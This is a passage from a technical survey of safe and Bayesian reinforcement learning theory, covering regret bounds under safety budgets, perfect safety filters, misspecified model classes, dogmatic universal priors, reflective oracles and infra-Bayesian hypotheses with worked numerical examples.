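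Wendl and colleagues bound the total regret against the best safe policy over N episodes by a constant times

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much the agent could still learn about the environment from its data. If Γ stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would reduce the average regret tenfold. But Γ grows with N, and the bound shows improvement only if it grows more slowly than N^(1/7).

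These theorems require a lot of prior knowledge. The designer must know limits on how sharply and how irregularly the environment's behaviour can vary, and the random disturbances must be normally distributed. The true dynamics must always lie within the model's stated range of uncertainty. The conservative policy must meet the budget under every world-model that is plausible at the start. The regret bound also requires that this policy's expected cost from any state be no higher than the best safe policy's. The environment must reset after each episode.

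### Simulations and a real race car

Wendl and colleagues ran SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking robots and a race car. They trained the conservative policy in a simulator whose physics differed from the test environment, then let SOOPER continue learning in the test environment. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on every task, over five runs per task and with costs averaged over 128 trajectories. It earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the budget.

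In another experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a target half the usual size. SOOPER learned to do this well starting from a policy trained on the larger target, but agents that started from scratch failed to learn it within 200 episodes. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, which suggests that it can tolerate some violation of the noise assumption.

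The hardware trial used a remote-controlled car that made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward over five runs and kept the average cost within the budget during learning. SOOPER also improved the reward and met the budget in a second trial, with a policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving.

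The results are encouraging for a method that learns on a real machine, but they do not confirm the theorem's assumptions. SOOPER estimated uncertainty from disagreement between neural networks, which can all be wrong in the same way. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a light touch used less of the budget than a fast collision.

A budget on expected cost also permits rare catastrophes. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1,000 and the budget is 10 per episode, the agent may cause a catastrophe in 1% of episodes.

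### Learning under a perfect safety filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the probability of ever entering a failure state to be exactly zero. Its safe set is the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in this set. A safety filter blocks some actions and substitutes others. The paper's perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged.

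Many researchers have assumed that such a filter must limit what the agent learns. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter has no such effect in the long run:

- The agent never leaves the safe set, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
- An algorithm that would converge in ordinary environments with discounted, bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place.
- If the learned policy is within ε of the best possible value in the filtered environment, then the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy.

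The third result holds mainly because the filter removes no useful options. Every safe action is still available, and proposing an unsafe action has the same effect as proposing its safe replacement. The agent therefore faces the same choice as one that may pick only safe actions.

But the filter has to stay in place after training. The car can propose accelerating towards the pedestrian every time without losing any reward, because the filter makes it brake, so it never has to learn that accelerating is dangerous. If an engineer removes the filter to save computing time, the same policy causes a crash. An agent trained with a large enough penalty would have a reason to learn to brake by itself.

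The theorem assumes that training starts inside the safe set, that the environment's rules stay the same, that a perfect filter exists, and that disturbances are bounded. SOOPER's theorem instead assumes normally distributed noise, which gives any action a tiny chance of leading almost anywhere, including to a failure state. The safe set is then empty, so the two theorems cannot apply to the same environment.

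Exact methods for computing the safe set become impractical above about six variables. Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car with more than 40 observed variables. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether an action was safe. It reduced violations compared with two standard methods, but some still occurred. The other filter simulated the proposed action followed by emergency manoeuvres, and allowed the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as a standstill, within a fixed number of steps.

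The simulating filter allowed no violations in five runs of 100,000 steps on one task and 150,000 on another. The filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, and on the second task they learned faster and earned more. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the agent from wasting time on unsafe actions. They leave the general effect on learning speed to future work.

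### Requiring a safe stop

If its horizon is too short, a filter that requires a standstill can block safe actions. Suppose the pedestrian in the first example is 11 cells away instead of 10. The car can now accelerate from 3 to 4 and still stop with one cell to spare, but this takes five steps. A four-step simulation ends with the car still moving at speed 1, so the filter blocks the action. With the pedestrian 10 cells away, the simulation ends in a crash, and the filter blocks the action too. The short horizon therefore does not endanger the pedestrian, as it could with a planner that only looks for crashes.

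The four-step filter does reduce performance. Accelerating from 3 to 4 and then stopping always takes five steps, so the filter never allows the car to reach its top speed, even on an empty road. The filter is no longer perfect, and the agent can at most learn the optimal policy for a car with a top speed of 3. Simulating one more step allows the car to accelerate to 4 again.

A longer simulation does not correct a wrong model of the brakes. If the real car slides one cell further than the simulated one, a five-step filter lets the real car accelerate when the pedestrian is 11 cells away, and it hits the pedestrian. Simulating 50 steps would give the same result, because the simulated car stops within the first five.

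## When the true environment is outside the model class

The car with the wrong brake model crashes because its only world-model is false. Most of the theorems so far exclude this case by assuming prior support. Their proofs use this assumption to keep the true environment among the models that guide the agent. If the true environment was never in the class, the agent can discard every model that would have kept it safe.

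### Becoming certain of a wrong world-model

Suppose waiting pays 0.5 per step, a light comes on during 70% of waits, and pressing the button pays 0 forever. The agent considers only two world-models, and both are wrong:

| | Prior weight | Light during a wait | Reward per step after pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | none | 70% | 0 |
| Bold model | 0.1 | 80% | 1 |
| Timid model | 0.9 | 50% | 0.2 |

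At first the agent waits, because pressing has an expected reward of only 0.28 per step under the mixture. Each light multiplies the odds on the bold model by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each wait without a light multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After 200 waits with 140 lights, the odds on the bold model are about 5,600 to 1. The agent is now almost certain that pressing gives a reward of 1 per step, so it presses.

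Pessimism only delays this. An agent with a coverage fraction of κ = 0.999 keeps the timid model in its set for about 170 waits. Making 1 − κ ten times smaller adds about 43 waits.

Both models assign probability 0 to the first reward of 0. When that reward arrives, Bayes' rule divides 0 by 0, so the agent's posterior is undefined.

The bold model wins because it has the smaller KL divergence from the truth:

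0.7 · ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.028 nats per wait

The timid model's divergence is 0.082, and the log odds grow on average by the difference, 0.054 per wait. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general result for independent observations and a finite list of models: if one model has the smallest divergence from the truth, the posterior concentrates on it even when every model is wrong. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for infinite classes.

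The closest model may not be the most useful. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) points out that the posterior concentrates on the same model no matter what quantity the user wants to estimate. Here all the data come from waiting, so a model's errors about pressing don't affect its weight.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) notes that even when two models are equally wrong, the posterior may put nearly all its weight on one of them. If the light comes on half the time and the models predict 30% and 70%, there is a 78% chance that after 1,000 waits one model has at least 1,000 times the weight of the other. The same paper cites a 2007 result by Grünwald and Langford, who found an infinite class in which the posterior always puts most of its weight on some bad model, although which one keeps changing.

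### Why a universal class is not enough

A designer might include every computable environment in the model class, as AIXI does, so that prior support holds if the world is computable. But prior support requires only that the true environment have positive weight, and the agent's behaviour also depends on how the prior distributes the remaining weight.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct what they call a dogmatic prior. It makes an agent follow a fixed policy out of fear of what would happen if it stopped:

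1. Choose any computable policy, such as always waiting, and any Bayes mixture ξ over the universal class.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the policy and gives a reward of 0 forever once it departs.
3. Form a new mixture with weight 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).
4. While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so these weights never change.
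5. Departing is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so in the new mixture it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore keeps to the policy as long as ξ values it at more than ε.

With ε = 0.1, the agent is 91% sure that pressing the button leads to permanent zero reward. It therefore values pressing at no more than 0.091, compared with 0.5 for waiting, so it waits forever, even if A is true and pressing would double its reward. The true environment still has one eleventh of the weight it had in ξ, and the agent predicts the results of waiting as accurately as before.

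The new mixture is as universal as the old one. It corresponds to a different choice of programming language for measuring program length, and no one has found a principled way to choose one. Leike and Hutter conclude that for any computable policy, however bad, some universal prior makes AIXI earn almost exactly what that policy earns in every environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the construction to classes that do not contain their own Bayes mixture. It pairs every world-model with a second version that has much more prior weight and penalizes any departure from the policy.

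A bounded lifetime makes the problem worse. If the agent counts reward only for its first m steps, there are finitely many histories, and a single ε can be small enough for all of them. For every policy, computable or not, there is then a universal prior under which it is the only optimal policy. Leike and Hutter also describe a prior under which all policies are equally good. It scrambles the agent's first m actions with a random string before they can affect anything, so every sequence of actions leads to the same forecast. They admit that this prior is unnatural, since it is built for a particular m and fails if the lifetime grows.

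Golden Handcuffs deliberately uses a similar fear, but its designers choose what the agent fears. An agent with an accidentally dogmatic prior needs some other way to discover its mistake. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling. With ε = 0.1, this agent would draw its world-model from ξ about 9% of the time and might then press the button, which is fatal if B is true. A mentor is safer, and would refute ν the first time they departed from the policy and earned a reward. If the mentor also always waits, however, the agent will keep its fear.

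### Environments that contain equally complex agents

Even a universal model class can exclude the true environment. AIXI is incomputable, so if two AIXIs share a world, each one's environment contains something that no computable world-model can reproduce. Less powerful agents face the same problem, because a Bayesian learner usually needs more computation than the world-models it considers. In the debate variant of BoMAI, for example, each debater's true environment includes another BoMAI.

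In 1993 the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player in a repeated game gives positive prior weight to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They called this positive weight a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies of Bayesian players who consider exactly that class.

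Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The class contains every strategy that cooperates until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any belief about such an opponent is also in the class, so the class has a grain of truth. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the class loses this property because the best response may lie outside it.

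One solution for a much larger class uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced. A program can call the oracle to check whether another program outputs 1 with probability above p, and that other program may call the same oracle. The oracle must return yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

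Allowing the oracle to answer at random avoids a paradox. A program could query the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then do the opposite of the answer. A definite yes or no would be false. If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and in that case the oracle may give any answer.

The class consists of all environments that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. Leike and colleagues show that it has a grain of truth in three steps:

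1. The Bayes mixture over the class is itself in the class.
2. An agent with the oracle can act optimally in any environment of the class. To choose between two actions worth 0.7 and 0.5, it constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and asks whether this is above 0.5. The answer is yes, so it takes the first action. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may pick either.
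3. An environment that contains other Bayes-optimal agents is therefore also in the class.

No computer can provide a reflective oracle, but a program can approximate at least one by repeatedly revising its answers. The answers eventually converge, although nobody can tell when they have become accurate.

A grain of truth does not guarantee that agents behave well. In matching pennies, the first player wins if the two coins match and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give both players dogmatic priors, so that the first repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads. The second player wins only a third of the time. It could win every round by learning the pattern, but it never tries. Leike and colleagues prove convergence to near-equilibrium in unknown environments only for agents that explore enough, such as those that use Thompson sampling, and these agents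 also enter traps.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) corrects and extends this work. It finds that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and proves that Bayesian players in a known, repeated game converge without added exploration. Payoffs in such a game depend only on the current round, so no move can do lasting damage.

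All the players must also use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A designer who relies on the oracle must therefore make an assumption about how all the other players reason, instead of assuming that the class contains the true environment.

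### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

A designer can also use hypotheses that describe the environment only partially. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each plan by the distribution in the set under which that plan does worst. The hypothesis is true if the set contains the true distribution, so it can leave open whatever the designer can't predict.

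*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two slot machines that pay 1 or 0. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, perhaps a hostile one, picks new probabilities within these ranges at every step. The worst case is 0.3 for the first machine and 0.4 for the second, so the agent always plays the second and expects at least 0.4 per step. It does so even if the first machine has paid more, because the mechanism could change at any moment.

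A Bayesian agent would need a prior over the mechanism's behaviour. A uniform prior also favours the second machine, but a prior concentrated on 0.7 and 0.4 favours the first machine, which may yield only 0.3.

Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating a single one. Suppose a light comes on with probability 0.5 under both P and Q, the two distributions in a set, and the agent goes left or right if it does:

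| | Reward under P | Reward under Q |
|---|---|---|
| No light | 0 | 1 |
| Light, go left | 1 | 0.4 |
| Light, go right | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Before the light, a plan to go left is worth 0.5 under P and 0.7 under Q, and a plan to go right is worth 0.3 and 0.8. The worst cases are 0.5 and 0.3, so the agent plans to go left. But if it sees the light and then considers only what can still happen, the worst cases become 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right, and it goes right. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this reversal by adding the expected reward from the branch that did not happen, which is 0 under P and 0.5 under Q, and keeping the weight of 0.5 on the branch that did, so the worst cases remain 0.5 and 0.3.

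### A regret bound without an exact world-model

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, show that an agent can learn with hypotheses of this kind. In each round the agent picks an action, and the environment picks any distribution over outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that action. The environment may be hostile and may take the whole history into account. Over T rounds, the regret is

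T · (highest reward per round that the true hypothesis guarantees) − expected total reward

In the slot machine example, the guaranteed reward is 0.4 per round. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a bound that covers the whole class then holds for the true hypothesis that guarantees the most reward.

For a finite class, the prediction method resembles a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts violate it. An extra bettor profits when the forecasts predict too much reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can end up with more than this total, which limits how wrong the forecasts can be overall. With a million hypotheses, the forecasts' total violation of the true one, measured in squared distance between distributions, is at most about 19 with 99% probability,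 for any number of rounds.

The regret bound closest to reinforcement learning treats each episode as one round. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the regret is of order

H · √(S³ · A · T)

ignoring logarithms. For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the average regret falls below 0.1 per episode after about 160 million episodes if the constant is 1. Earlier work had regret that grew like T^(2/3) instead of √T.

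The theorem requires finitely many observable states and an environment that resets after each episode. The hypothesis must also allow at least one behaviour of the environment under which no policy has an expected total reward above 1 from any point to the end of an episode. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve similar regret.

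The bound does not protect against lasting traps, because the true hypothesis has to hold in every round whatever the agent has done before. Suppose B is true and the world never resets. The hypothesis "waiting gives a reward of at least 0.5" is false, since waiting gives 0 after a press. A hypothesis that remains true after a press can guarantee only 0, and an agent that presses at once has no regret compared with 0. If the agent's whole life were treated as a single episode, a hypothesis could account for the trap, but then T = 1 and the bound in the example above is about 1,265, on a scale where 1 is a good result. A useful theorem for traps would need another source of information about them, such as the mentor in Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning.

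Experiments have not filled this gap. Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on two machines, one that paid out 70% of the time and one that paid out 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the player sometimes lost 1,000 on the better machine. The agent planned for the worst case instead of assigning a probability to being in a risky world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
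|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 610 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did well without a correct prior, but its caution reduced its reward when most worlds were safe. The Bayesian agent that failed had risky worlds among its hypotheses, but its prior was bad because it gave them a weight of only 1%. The loss of 1,000 did not affect later rounds. The implementation handles only problems in which the state does not change, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

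The designer must also decide how wide to make each set. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) proposes surrounding each model with every distribution within a chosen KL divergence of it. For the bold model, a divergence of 0.028 is enough to include the light's true behaviour. Including the button's true behaviour would require a divergence of 4.6 if the bold model gave the trap a 1% chance, and an infinite divergence if it gave the trap no chance. Data from waiting can help a designer estimate the divergence needed for the light, but not for the button.

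### Checking a guarantee that rests on prior support

When the true environment μ is outside the model class, its prior weight w(μ) is 0, so BoMAI's limit on asking and Golden Handcuffs' limit on safety deferrals both become infinite. The Golden Handcuffs safety theorem is unaffected, because w(μ) does not appear in it.

If the claim relies on a high posterior weight, the reader should check how well the favoured world-model fits the data on its own. The bold model predicts that the light will come on about 800 times in 1,000 waits. If it comes on only 700 times, that is almost 8 standard deviations too few, however badly the other model fits. An agent that rejects candidates at run time, like Fulton and Platzer's, can at least detect when it has rejected them all. Such tests cover only the actions that someone has taken. If no one has pressed, a world-model that gave the light a 70% chance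 and predicted a reward of 1 for pressing would pass these tests.

For an untried action, it helps to give each world-model a twin that differs only in what follows that action, and then to vary the twin's weight. A and B are such twins. With γ = 0.99, an averaging agent presses the button if the weight on A is above about 0.53 and otherwise waits. Waiting does not change this weight, so the designer has to justify the prior.

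Experiments are often built so that the model class includes the true environment, as in the cruise control, travel agency and exploding bandit tests. A developer can remove the true environment from the class, rerun the experiment and see whether the agent asks for help or carries on confidently.

The reader should also list the people and programs in the environment that try to predict the agent, and ask whether any world-model in the class could simulate them. If the answer relies on a reflective oracle, there must be a reason to think that these predictors all use the same one.

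When the hypotheses are sets, the usefulness of a regret bound depends on whether the hypothesis assumed to be true would still hold after the agent's worst available action, and on how much reward that hypothesis guarantees. If it holds only because it allows a reward of 0 forever, the regret bound is compatible with any behaviour.
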